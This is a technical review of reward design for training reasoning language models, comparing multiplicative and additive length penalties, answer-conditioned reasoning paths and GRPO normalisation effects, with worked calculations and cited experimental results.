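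One covariance therefore determines the answer to both questions. For paths A and B alone, expected correctness changes by −0.0225 ÷ 0.525 ≈ −0.043, falling from 0.600 to about 0.557. With path C included, it changes by 0.055 ÷ 0.35 ≈ +0.157, rising from 0.400 to the same 0.557. This step is idealised, because real training adjusts a network's weights, not the probability of each path separately. A smaller step towards the same distribution changes expected correctness in the same direction.

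The formula also shows how 0-or-1 marks can satisfy the covariance condition while training still lowers accuracy. In the previous section, a long approach was always right with η = 0.5, and a brief one was right 60% of the time with η = 1. If the model uses each half the time, p = 0.8 and E[S] = 0.55, so the covariance over finished answers is 0.2 × 0.55 = +0.11. But the two approaches have average likelihoods of 1 and 0.6 and average utilities of 0.5 and 0.6. The covariance between those averages is

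(1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6) ÷ 2 − 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.43 − 0.44 = −0.01

The remaining +0.12 comes from the difference between right and wrong answers within the brief approach. The model can't benefit from that part, because it can only change how often it uses each approach. Reweighting the approaches by utility changes accuracy by −0.01 ÷ 0.55 ≈ −0.018, from 80% to about 78%.

### The same formula in evolutionary biology

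Biologists know this result as the Price equation, after George Price, who used it to describe natural selection. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it as

change in average trait = Cov(w, trait) + E[w × change in the trait between parent and offspring]

Here w is relative fitness, the factor by which each parent's share of the population is multiplied, and its average is 1. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of changes in transmission. Reasoning paths don't change when they become more or less common, so the second term is zero. With w = S ÷ E[S] and L as the trait, the first term becomes Cov(L, S) ÷ E[S].

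Proposition 1 is the case where w = L ÷ E[L] and the trait is utility. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) describes Bayesian updating the same way, with the likelihood divided by its average as fitness. If the trait is L itself, the covariance becomes a variance and the formula gives the gain that Lin and colleagues derived.

Gardner also explains that selection depends on the slope of the straight line that best fits fitness against the trait, multiplied by the variance of the trait. The relationship itself doesn't have to be linear. Applied here, with the best-fitting line for utility against correctness likelihood, this gives

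gain in utility = slope × Var(L) ÷ E[L]

The change in utility is the slope times the gain in correctness. For A and B, the slope is (0.45 − 0.60) ÷ (0.9 − 0.3) = −0.25, so utility changes by −0.25 × 0.15 = −0.0375, as before. In the three-path case, the slope is about +0.39 and the gain in correctness is 0.35, so utility rises by 0.1375.

Gardner stresses that the Price equation is an identity and predicts nothing without further assumptions. The same is true of Proposition 1. It reduces the question to one measurable number, but whether that number is positive depends on the paths a particular model writes.

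The size of the covariance matters too. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) compares training on attempts that succeed under a stand-in measure with training on real successes. To find what fraction of the real measure's benefit the stand-in provides, divide the stand-in's relative spread (standard deviation divided by mean) by the real measure's, then multiply by the correlation between the two. For the three example paths, L and S have a correlation of about 0.58 and the ratio of spreads is about 0.78, so reweighting by utility raises correctness by 45% as much as reweighting by L would. A stand-in with a larger relative spread than the real measure can make up for an imperfect correlation, but not for a negative one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) bases a definition of reward hacking on a similar correlation.

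### The condition changes between questions and during training

Proposition 1 applies to the paths for one question, and pooling questions can hide a failure of its condition. Suppose a second, harder question has two paths with a tenth of the likelihoods and utilities of A and B, so L = 0.09 and 0.03, and S = 0.045 and 0.06. The covariance of L and S is negative within each question but about +0.052 over all four paths, because the easier question has both higher likelihoods and higher utilities. A positive correlation across a benchmark would therefore not show that the condition holds for any question in it.

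Training can also break a condition that held at the start. This table shows what happens if the model reweights the three example paths by utility again and again, with their scores fixed:

| Rounds of reweighting | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Expected correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.557 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.516 |
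| 3 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.478 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.391 |

The first round removes C, and correctness jumps. That leaves only the reversed pair, so the covariance is negative and every further round lowers correctness. After six rounds the model is less accurate than when it started. The condition held before training, so a designer who checked it only then would have missed the problem.

Chen and colleagues report that paths written with the answer in view were at first shorter than unaided ones, and they say this verifies Proposition 1. This is weak evidence, because the proposition concerns utility, and a path can be short because it leaves out reasoning that the model needs. Late in training, the unaided paths became the shorter ones, so the distribution over which the condition must hold had changed.

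Testing the condition directly would take little extra computation, because their method already computes ln L(z) and the length of each unaided path, which are enough to calculate L, η and S. A covariance estimated from four paths per question is noisy, but averaging it over many questions and tracking that average through training would show whether the condition usually holds and when it starts to fail.

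### A prompt only approximates the ideal distribution

The proof also assumes that the sampled paths come from q(z), the ordinary distribution reweighted by L. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody can sample from this distribution directly. When marks are 0 or 1, rejection sampling is exact but slow. It lets the model attempt the question unaided and keeps only the attempts that succeed. If the model succeeds with probability p, each kept path takes 1 ÷ p attempts on average, so a question it solves once in a thousand tries needs about a thousand attempts. Showing the model the answer was supposed to fix this scarcity of successes. The kept paths also go out of date, because the ideal distribution shifts whenever training updates the model. Phan and colleagues therefore keep one path per question in memory and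 replace it whenever a new attempt succeeds.

Chen and colleagues instead put the answer in the prompt and ask for an explanation that leads to it. They call this an "engineering approximation" of the ideal distribution. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) also distinguishes the paths a model writes when given an answer hint from the ideal distribution, which reweights the model's own paths by their chance of giving a correct answer. The two differ because reweighting only changes how often the model writes paths it already would, while the prompt makes it write a new kind of text.

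An experiment by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, shows how much this can matter. They had Qwen3-8B solve 935 mathematics problems twice, once from the question alone and once after being shown the answer and asked to reason towards it. They kept only the paths with correct final answers and trained one copy of the model on each set. The first set is a rejection sample from the ideal distribution, because it consists of unaided attempts that succeeded. The second set contains the paths that the model produced when prompted with the answer.

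The copy trained on unaided paths scored 95.1% on MATH-500, about the same as the original model, while the copy trained on answer-shown paths scored 78.9%. On AIME problems, they scored 71.7% and 44.4% respectively. If the prompt had sampled from the ideal distribution, the two sets of paths would have been statistically alike and the scores should have been close.

The answer-shown paths usually stated the answer early and then justified it. They were also shorter, with a median of 18,200 characters against 24,700. Under a power law with α = 0.5, that difference alone would raise η by about 16%, so an efficiency factor would score them higher. But in the test, the model trained on them wrote longer paths than the model trained on unaided paths. Lee and colleagues ruled out short training paths as the cause by cutting the unaided paths to matching lengths, which left accuracy at 95.0%.

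Most of the loss came from the instruction. When the prompt still showed the answer but told the model to derive the result first, the loss shrank from 16.2 points to 4.3, and with more neutral instructions it was about one point. Chen and colleagues adopted a prompt that closely follows Lin and colleagues'. It asks for an explanation that "logically leads to the reference answer", along with verification and backtracking, so it probably falls between the harmful instruction and the milder ones.

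That prompt also forbids any hint that the model has seen the answer. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, tested such instructions on chat questions with full written responses as the answers. The model used fewer words from the answer, but the answer influenced its choice of each next token more strongly. They suggest that a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid revealing it.

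Chen and colleagues' filter, which compares ln L(z) with the baseline, may not catch such paths. A path that states the answer halfway through can pass easily, since the model only has to copy the answer. Peng and colleagues measure nearly the same quantity, the rise in the answer's log-probability after the model reads the path, and treat a very high value as a sign that the path gives the answer away. They accept that sound reasoning also raises this value, so it can't distinguish a good derivation from a leak.

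Even so, prompts that show the answer can be useful. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B using such prompts and got 40.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, against 35.0% with GRPO. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the same model scored 29.8 points lower on MATH-500 after training on reasoning paths written with the answer shown than after training on paths written without it. The two methods differ in several ways. Lee and colleagues trained the model to imitate every correct path, while Lin and colleagues rewarded only paths that made the right answer more likely than the model's own attempts did. Lin and colleagues also kept training the model to reason from the question alone, and found that removing this training lowered performance, especially in mathematics.

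## The case for multiplying correctness by a length factor

Li and colleagues argue for multiplication because an added length term lets a model earn reward for being brief even when its answer is wrong. Under R + λη, where R is the correctness reward and η is higher for shorter answers, a model that can't solve a question still scores more by giving up sooner. Under R × η, a wrong answer marked 0 scores 0 at any length, so brevity raises the reward only when the answer is right. They call their method Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³).

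### Why a small λ doesn't solve the problem

The obvious reply is to keep λ small, but GRPO can undo that. Take the four answers from the first section, with lengths of 6,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 5,000 tokens and efficiency factors of 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, and suppose this time that all four are wrong. The additive rewards are 0.4λ, 0.8λ, 0.9λ and 0.5λ. Their mean is 0.65λ and their standard deviation is about 0.206λ, so λ cancels in every advantage:

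6,000 tokens: (0.4λ − 0.65λ) ÷ 0.206λ = −1.21

2,000 tokens: (0.8λ − 0.65λ) ÷ 0.206λ = +0.73

1,000 tokens: (0.9λ − 0.65λ) ÷ 0.206λ = +1.21

5,000 tokens: (0.5λ − 0.65λ) ÷ 0.206λ = −0.73

A λ of 0.001 gives essentially the same advantages as a λ of 1. On every question the model can't yet solve, training pushes it at full strength towards shorter wrong answers, and a model that reasons less will probably fail more questions. Multiplying correctness by the length factor gives all four answers a reward of 0, so the group has no effect on training.

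This may be why additive shaping failed at every λ Li and colleagues tried, with answers shrinking fast and task reward falling. Their run with Kimi k1.5's reward also collapsed. That reward penalizes long wrong answers, so when every answer in a group is wrong, the shorter ones score above the mean and GRPO reinforces them.

### The two propositions

Proposition 3.1 in the GR³ paper writes out how far an additive reward lies from its group's average:

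(R + λη) − average = (R − average R) + λ × (η − average η)

The length deviation enters with weight λ whether the answer is right or wrong. Proposition 3.2 does the same for the product:

Rη − average = R × (η − average η) + average η × (R − average R) − Cov(R, η)

Here the answer's own reward multiplies its length deviation. The second term measures correctness, and the third is the same for every answer in the group. In the original group of four, where two answers were right, the average R is 0.5, the average η is 0.65 and the covariance is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.65 = −0.025. The terms are:

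| Answer | Length | Correctness | Minus covariance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 6,000 tokens | −0.25 | +0.325 | +0.025 | +0.10 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | +0.15 | +0.325 | +0.025 | +0.50 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | −0.325 | +0.025 | −0.30 |
| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | 0 | −0.325 | +0.025 | −0.30 |

Both propositions are algebraic identities, so neither shows what a model will learn. Li and colleagues conclude from them that length control is weak when rewards are low and strengthens as the model improves. That holds within a group, where a poor answer's length counts for less than a good one's, but not between groups, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If a grader gives all four answers 0.1, the products are 0.04, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.05, and the advantages are again −1.21, +0.73, +1.21 and −0.73. The length signal disappears only when the rewards are exactly zero.

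The same thing happens when every answer is right, and Arora and Zanette had noticed it a year earlier. With their reward, correct answers score between 1 − α and 1. If the scores are spread evenly over that range, their mean is 1 − α/2 and their standard deviation is α ÷ √12, so the shortest answer's advantage is

(α/2) ÷ (α ÷ √12) = √3 ≈ 1.73

for any α. When they trained with this division, answers shortened quickly and accuracy dropped sharply, so their method leaves it out. Li and colleagues keep the division and discard any group in which every answer gets the top reward.

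### GR³'s factor and its equivalence to a gate

The GR³ reward is

R × 1 ÷ (1 + α × length ÷ the group's average length)

With α = 0.33, the value used for mathematics, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward. An answer half that length keeps 86%, and one twice that length keeps 60%. Because length is measured against the group's average, answers to a hard question that draws long responses from the model can be longer than answers to an easy one for the same penalty, which a fixed limit can't allow. When Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a 4,000-token cut-off, it scored 32.5% on the 2024 AIME after 800 steps, compared with 41.0% for plain GRPO and 44.0% for GR³.

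They choose α in a short calibration run before the main training. The test is whether an answer with the top reward and average length would score at least the group mean:

top reward ÷ (1 + α) ≥ mean of the shaped rewards

The method uses the largest α that protects a typical good answer from sign reversal in about 99.9% of groups. It doesn't protect every good answer, because some correct answers provably fall below the group mean when most of the group is right.

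The GR³ paper proves that, for marks of 0 or 1, multiplying the mark R by a length factor η is equivalent to adding a gated penalty of η − 1, which applies only to correct answers. A wrong answer has R = 0 and no penalty, so both rewards are 0. A correct answer has R = 1, so the product is η and the gated reward is 1 + (η − 1), which is also η. Any gated penalty can likewise be turned into a factor by adding 1 to it.

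A correct answer scores higher than every wrong one exactly when its length factor is above zero. Only some published rewards guarantee a positive factor.

### Earlier rewards of the same kind

Arora and Zanette give a correct answer a reward of 1 − α × f, which never falls below 1 − α and so stays above zero. Here f is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. Its input is the answer's length minus the average length of the correct answers, divided by the standard deviation of those lengths.

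Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained one model with each kind of reward. Each prompt specifies a target length in tokens, which L1-Exact has to match. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.0003 for each token above or below the target. A correct answer that misses by 3,500 tokens therefore scores 1 − 1.05 = −0.05, just below the 0 for a wrong answer of exactly the right length. Such misses should be rare, because training answers were capped at about 4,000 tokens.

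L1-Max only has to stay under the number, and its reward multiplies:

mark × (α × (target − length) + 0.5), with the bracket limited to between 0 and 1

A correct answer on target scores 0.5. Aggarwal and Welleck say they chose this value so that a correct answer slightly over budget still scores higher than a wrong one. This stops working once the answer is long enough for the length factor to reach zero. They state α = 0.0003 only for L1-Exact, but if L1-Max used the same value, the factor would reach zero at 0.5 ÷ 0.0003 ≈ 1,667 tokens over budget. Any longer correct answer would tie with the wrong ones, though multiplying by correctness ensures it would never score below them.

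L1-Max matched the accuracy of the same base model trained without length targets, while L1-Exact scored about one point lower. This is weak evidence about the effect of multiplication, because L1-Max started from the finished L1-Exact model and had an easier target.

The powered length penalty in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers a stronger guarantee, that every correct answer scores above 1. A correct answer receives 1 + α ÷ length^γ and a wrong one receives 0. With α = 4 and γ = 0.5, the bonus is 0.40 at 100 tokens and 0.04 at 10,000. A few hundred extra tokens therefore reduce the reward substantially on an easy question, where answers are short, but hardly change it on a hard one. Like Arora and Zanette, Ling, Chen and colleagues train without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Dividing by it would erase this difference between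 easy and hard questions whenever all the answers were right.

*HMPO* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a much harsher product. It sets the budget at the median length of the correct answers in a group. A correct answer of length n under budget b scores the smaller of 1 and cos(πn ÷ 2b) + 0.8, and a correct answer at or over the budget scores 0. Correct answers therefore get full marks until n is about 87% of b. Beyond that, the score falls toward 0.8 as n approaches b, then drops to 0 at the median.

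About half the correct answers therefore score 0, the same as the wrong ones. If only one answer in the group is correct, its length is the median, so it also scores 0, and the model learns nothing from a question it solved once in ten attempts. Zheng and colleagues describe this reward as putting correctness first and length second, but it withholds reward from many correct answers as well as from short wrong ones.

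### What happened in training

The main GR³ runs started from a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. For mathematics and code, Li and colleagues report these scores and average tokens per answer:

| Test | Before training | Plain GRPO | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.4%, 13,213 | 57.1%, 11,079 | 60.1%, 7,923 |
| AIME 2025 | 39.4%, 14,032 | 44.7%, 12,540 | 46.9%, 8,582 |
| AMC 2023 | 89.8%, 6,385 | 90.3%, 7,256 | 93.0%, 3,090 |
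| MATH-500 | 92.1%, 3,994 | 92.1%, 5,006 | 94.0%, 1,764 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 37.7%, 11,496 | 42.4%, 10,956 | 41.6%, 7,504 |
| MultiPL-E (code) | 69.7%, 4,121 | 71.1%, 4,794 | 70.9%, 2,127 |

Responses were much shorter on every test, and accuracy in mathematics also rose. GR³'s accuracy lead over plain GRPO is less certain. Each year's AIME has only 30 questions, so a three-point lead is about one question, and GR³ scored slightly below GRPO on code. Still, these results show that a length penalty needn't reduce accuracy, at least on these tests.

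Li and colleagues suggest that GR³ beats plain GRPO because shorter answers concentrate the reward on the steps that matter. They illustrate this with a question about a skater who faces north and spins 2,250 degrees to her right. The GR³ model works out that this is six full turns plus 90 degrees and answers east. The GRPO model finds the same 90 degrees, then recalculates it several times, checks whether right means clockwise, and never gives a final answer. Another possible explanation is the 16,384-token limit on training answers, since shorter answers are less likely to be cut off before they reach a correct solution.

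Multiplication can't explain any of GR³'s advantage over gated penalties, because the equivalence proof shows that the two are the same when marks are 0 or 1. LC-R1, an earlier method, gives a length bonus only to correct answers, so it is also a product. Its 7-billion-parameter model used 7,548 tokens on the 2024 AIME, close to GR³'s 7,923, but scored 47.9% against GR³'s 60.1%. Something other than multiplication must account for those twelve points, such as the strength of the penalty, the training data or the length of training.

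Li and colleagues also report that Arora and Zanette's reward brought the 1.5-billion-parameter model down to 60.5% on MATH-500, while GR³ reached 88.7%. They attribute the drop to the standard deviation inside the sigmoid. On easy questions the answers have similar lengths, so the standard deviation is very small and a few extra tokens count as a large excess.

A simpler explanation is the standard GRPO advantage, which their appendix says all their experiments used. It includes the division that Arora and Zanette had warned against and removed. On easy questions, where all the answers are often right, that division would have applied the length penalty at full strength whatever its weight. Cutting the weight from 0.2 to 0.01 raised the score only to 76.0%, still well below GR³. In Arora and Zanette's runs, without the division, a 7-billion-parameter model shortened its answers on MATH by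 30% and lost 1% in accuracy.

The evidence against rewarding wrong answers for brevity is more direct. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compares a length reward for all answers with one for correct answers only, and finds that the second gives higher accuracy and shorter answers. When wrong answers also received the reward, a short wrong answer and a long correct one received similar rewards, and the pressure to shorten correct answers weakened. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) cites another experiment in which penalizing only correct answers made training more stable, and says the reason is still an open question.

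Zheng and colleagues compared a product with a sum directly, on a 9-billion-parameter model. The product averaged 82.80% over five benchmarks and shortened answers by 46.0%, while the sum averaged 80.83% and shortened them by 41.7%. But their length term is already 0 for wrong answers, so wrong answers earn no length reward under the sum either. The two rewards differ for correct answers longer than the median, which score 1 under the sum and 0 under the product. The gap between the two averages is also smaller than the variation among products, since changing the constant in the formula from 0.8 to 0.4 lowered the product's average to 79.79%, below the sum's.

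The trade-off between brevity and accuracy remains with a multiplicative reward, even when answers are marked 0 or 1. In *Reconsidering Overthinking*, Zhen, Hong and colleagues (2025) multiply the mark by two factors. One falls as the share of text after the first correct statement of the answer grows, and the other falls when neighbouring passages before that point are too similar. This method cut reasoning length by about 40% while keeping accuracy competitive. Removing text after the answer had almost no effect on accuracy, but shortening the reasoning before it too much made accuracy worse.

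GR³'s factor allows such a loss. At α = 0.33, an answer a fifth of the average length keeps 94% of its reward, and one twice the average keeps 60%. If the longer answers are always right, the shorter ones earn more on average even when they are right only 65% of the time, since 0.65 × 0.938 ≈ 0.61 and 1 × 0.602 ≈ 0.60. Accuracy still rose in the mathematics runs, so this incentive can't have dominated there.

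### Where rewards are graded

Multiplication has something to add to gating when correctness is a matter of degree, because it needs no cut-off for what counts as correct. This is also where it can reverse the order. Take the same two lengths and suppose that a grader gives the long answer 0.7 and the short one 0.5. At α = 0.33:

long: 0.7 × 1 ÷ (1 + 0.33 × 2) = 0.7 × 0.602 ≈ 0.42

short: 0.5 × 1 ÷ (1 + 0.33 × 0.2) = 0.5 × 0.938 ≈ 0.47

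Multiplying correctness by a length factor can rank a worse short answer above a better long one. If the long answer has correctness 0.7 and length factor 0.602, and the short one has correctness 0.5 and length factor 0.938, their products are about 0.42 and 0.47, so the short answer ranks higher. Adding the length factor with a modest weight of λ = 0.5 would keep the long answer ahead, with a score of 0.7 + 0.301 ≈ 1.00 against 0.5 + 0.469 ≈ 0.97.

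The product does protect against very bad short answers. The next table shows how good the long answer has to be to outrank the short one, first when the factor multiplies the grade and then when the designer subtracts the same penalty, 1 − η, in full:

| Grade of the short answer | Long answer needs, if multiplied | Long answer needs, if subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | anything above 0 | 0.34 |
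| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Multiplying correctness by a length factor fully prevents a worthless short answer from outranking a correct long one, while subtracting a length penalty does little to prevent it. The two methods offer nearly the same protection against a mediocre short answer. So the argument that a model can't gain from brevity without quality holds for worthless answers, but not for answers that are merely worse than the long one.

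When quality is graded, a length factor can rank a worse short output above a better long one, so engineers have added safeguards. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that runs on a phone and predicts what a shopper will search for next. The model's reward multiplies a quality score between 0 and 1 by an exponential factor that falls as the reasoning exceeds a budget. The report gives the usual argument for multiplying, that it can only discount quality that already exists. But the system applies the factor only to outputs that pass a quality test, sets a minimum reward for those outputs, and checks each group for pairs that differ clearly in quality. If the length factor would reverse the ranking of such a pair, the system weakens the factor. If that fails, it drops length from the reward for that group.

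GR³'s chat experiments have no such check, but their α of 0.00133 is about 250 times smaller than the one for mathematics, so the length penalty can reverse the ranking of two answers only if their grades are nearly equal. The better of the two answers above would score 0.698 and the other 0.500.

Even this tiny penalty stopped the growth in length. With Qwen3-8B, trained without its reasoning mode, GR³ raised the score on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto from 77.2 to 92.8 while answer length barely changed, from 1,171 to 1,178 tokens. Plain GRPO reached 90.6 and doubled the length. On AlpacaEval, whose scores correct for length, GR³ scored 55.8 and GRPO 53.5. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, GRPO lowered the AlpacaEval score from 40.1 to 33.9, while GR³ raised it to 44.1. A reward model biased toward long answers probably adds very little reward for padding, so a very small penalty can cancel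 it.

These are good results for GR³, but they are weaker evidence for multiplication. When α is this small, multiplying R by η is almost the same as making a small subtraction, R − αR × (length ÷ average length). This differs noticeably from subtracting a fixed α only when all the grades in a group are close to zero. For instance, grades of 0.003 and 0.002 keep their order under the product but can swap under the fixed subtraction.

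Li and colleagues tested one alternative in chat, a penalty that applies only above a chosen grade. At every threshold they tried, it did worse than plain GRPO and made answers shorter than they had been before training. They attribute this to the jump in reward at the threshold. If α was 0.00133 here too, that jump is only about 0.0013 for an answer of average length, which seems too small to explain these results.

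## The case for an added penalty too small to outweigh correctness

A designer can also keep correct answers ranked above wrong ones by adding a small length term to the reward. If length always changes the reward by less than correctness does, a wrong answer can't outscore a correct one by being shorter. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) describes its own reward this way, calling correctness the "principal term" and length "a secondary shaping signal".

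### How small the penalty has to be

Suppose the reward is R + λη, with R equal to 1 or 0 and η higher for shorter answers. The order is most at risk when the correct answer is as long as possible and the wrong one as short as possible:

long correct answer: 1 + λ × lowest η

short wrong answer: 0 + λ × highest η

The correct answer scores higher as long as

λ × (highest η − lowest η) < 1

The 1 on the right is the gap between the two marks. With graded marks, replace it with the smallest difference in grade that the length penalty must not reverse. The bound preserves only the ranking, so a long correct answer can still score below its group's average and get a negative advantage.

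One reward that satisfies the bound easily is the mark minus 0.3 × length ÷ limit, where the limit is the most tokens the model may write. A correct answer scores at least 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, while a wrong answer always scores below 0.

The reward for Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compares each answer with the shortest and longest in its group. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Shorten After You’re Right*, give the formula:

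length score = 0.5 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

The length score runs from +0.5 for the shortest answer to −0.5 for the longest. A correct answer's reward is 1 plus λ times its length score. A wrong answer's reward is λ times its length score if that score is negative, and 0 otherwise. The lowest correct reward is 1 − 0.5λ and the highest wrong reward is 0, so every correct answer ranks above every wrong one for any λ below 2. If short wrong answers also got the bonus, the highest wrong reward would be 0.5λ, and λ would have to stay below 1.

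*To Think or Not to Think* uses a length term about as large as it can be without outweighing correctness. An answer earns 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. For each question, the method subtracts length ÷ limit from that mark if the model's shorter answers are more accurate, and adds it if the longer ones are. When it subtracts, a correct answer scores 0.9 at 10% of the limit and 0.1 at 90%, while a wrong answer at 10% scores −0.1. Both correct answers still outrank the wrong one, but the difference in length between them is worth 0.8, nearly as much as the full point for being correct.

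L1-Exact breaks the bound because, at its penalty of 0.0003 per token, missing the target length by 1 ÷ 0.0003 ≈ 3,333 tokens cancels the reward for a correct answer. Aggarwal and Welleck drew targets between 100 and 4,000 tokens, so an error that large requires either a target below about 670 tokens and an answer near the 4,000-token cap, or a target above 3,333 and a very short answer. About a third of the targets fall in those ranges. Such errors were probably rare by the end of training, because the model's average length on mathematics was within about 3% of the target.

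The penalty in *Read Before You Use* can also outweigh correctness, because an answer three times as long as the reference answer already loses a whole grade.

When the score is a path's likelihood of success, no fixed weight can satisfy the bound, since two likelihoods can be as close as you like. An added penalty does at least put a fixed price on length. Take the earlier paths A (likelihood 0.9, 8,000 tokens) and B (likelihood 0.3, 500 tokens), and subtract 0.3 × length ÷ 10,000:

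A: 0.9 − 0.24 = 0.66

B: 0.3 − 0.015 = 0.285

With the added penalty, path A wins comfortably, whereas multiplying by the power law at α = 0.5 ranked B first. If B's likelihood were 0.8, it would score 0.785 and win. For the longer path to win, its likelihood must be more than 0.225 higher than the shorter path's, whether the likelihoods are high or low. Designers can therefore see how much accuracy they are willing to give up for brevity. This is harder to see with a product because the answer depends on the ratio of the likelihoods.

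### Hard length limits

The simplest length penalty gives 0 to any answer over a fixed limit, so a long correct answer can tie with a wrong one but never score below it.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that hard limits had lowered accuracy in earlier work because of the training algorithm, not because the penalty was too crude. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with a limit of 4,000 tokens and changed the algorithm around it. Accuracy and average tokens per answer were:

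| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 93.6%, 3,999 | 94.2%, 1,634 |
| AIME 2024 | 55.4%, 13,241 | 55.6%, 3,230 |
| AMC | 82.9%, 7,461 | 84.4%, 2,512 |
| Minerva | 49.8%, 5,199 | 53.9%, 2,058 |
| OlympiadBench | 58.2%, 8,837 | 60.5%, 2,592 |

Answers became 69% shorter on average with no loss of accuracy on any test. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers became 77% shorter, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 29.8% to 34.4%.

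With ordinary GRPO and the same limit, accuracy on the AIME kept falling. Liu and colleagues replaced the group's standard deviation in the advantage formula with that of the whole training batch, and accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps. They also raised the cap on how much one update can increase a token's probability, because it was limiting words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" that start a new line of reasoning. They discarded questions on which all 16 answers got the same reward. Early in training, all 16 answers scored zero on nearly half the questions, mostly because every answer ran over the limit.

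When Liu and colleagues tried more elaborate penalties with the same recipe, including L1-Max's, the balance of accuracy and length changed but didn't improve. The hard limit also took less compute to train with, because the model can stop writing as soon as it reaches the limit. But on an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model, answers became 55% shorter while accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu and colleagues recovered the loss by adding only the largest weight changes to the original model, which still left answers 46% shorter.

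Wen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *SIRI*, also prefer a hard limit, because a graded penalty needs retuning for each length. They repeatedly tighten the limit from 16,384 tokens to 8,192 and relax it again. After three rounds, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME had risen from 28.2% to 43.6%, while its token use had fallen from 12,333 to 10,049. But a comparison model trained once at 8,000 tokens and then at 16,000 reached 42.8% with 10,453 tokens, so the repetition added little.

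### A collapse that the bound does not prevent

A length penalty too small to outweigh correctness can still greatly reduce accuracy. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* describes training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,200 steps in groups of 16, where the reward was the correctness score minus 0.3 × length ÷ limit. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 88.8% to 68.0%, and answers shrank from 5,553 tokens to 561. On the 2025 AIME, accuracy fell from 30% to zero. Training on correctness alone kept MATH-500 accuracy at 88.8% and shortened answers to 4,091 tokens.

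The model didn't even gain reward by collapsing. With the limit of 8,192 tokens used in training, its MATH-500 results give these average rewards:

before training: 0.888 − 0.3 × 5,553 ÷ 8,192 ≈ 0.685

step 400: 0.868 − 0.3 × 3,279 ÷ 8,192 ≈ 0.748

step 1,200: 0.680 − 0.3 × 561 ÷ 8,192 ≈ 0.659

These figures are approximate because the actual reward counted only the reasoning tokens and training used different problems. Still, the reward appears to have peaked at around step 400, after which further training lowered it, even though training was supposed to maximise it. That suggests a fault in how GRPO uses the reward.

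To find the cause, the researchers gave correct answers a brevity bonus of up to 0.3 and varied the weight of the length term for wrong answers. They ran the weight of 0 twice, from different random starts. The table gives MATH-500 accuracy and average tokens:

| Step | Weight 0, first run | Weight 0, second run | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 86.8%, 3,874 |
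| 600 | 88.0%, 3,937 | 80.6%, 1,634 | 76.0%, 1,598 | 83.8%, 1,823 | 87.6%, 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 62.8%, 832 | 82.8%, 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 | 61.8%, 991 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

Every run with a positive weight collapsed, and the smallest weight did about as much damage as the largest. The researchers conclude that length penalties on wrong answers are the main cause. But the second run with a weight of 0 ended with the lowest accuracy of any run. If every run had a 50% chance of collapsing regardless of its weight, all three runs with positive weights would collapse one time in eight.

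### Groups with no correct answer

When every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the weight of the length term, so a weight of 0.01 has the same effect as one of 0.10. Kimi k1.5's reward has the same problem. For four wrong answers of 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 6,000 tokens, the length terms at λ = 1 are 0, 0, −0.3 and −0.5. Their mean is −0.2 and their standard deviation is 0.212, so the advantages are +0.94, +0.94, −0.47 and −1.41. Any other positive λ gives the same advantages.

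How often this happens depends on the question. If the model solves a question with probability p, all 16 answers are wrong with probability (1 − p)¹⁶:

p = 0.20: 0.80¹⁶ ≈ 3%

p = 0.05: 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 44%

p = 0.01: 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 85%

At p = 0.7, this practically never happens. But a model with an average accuracy of 70% can still produce many such groups if some of its training questions are far too hard for it.

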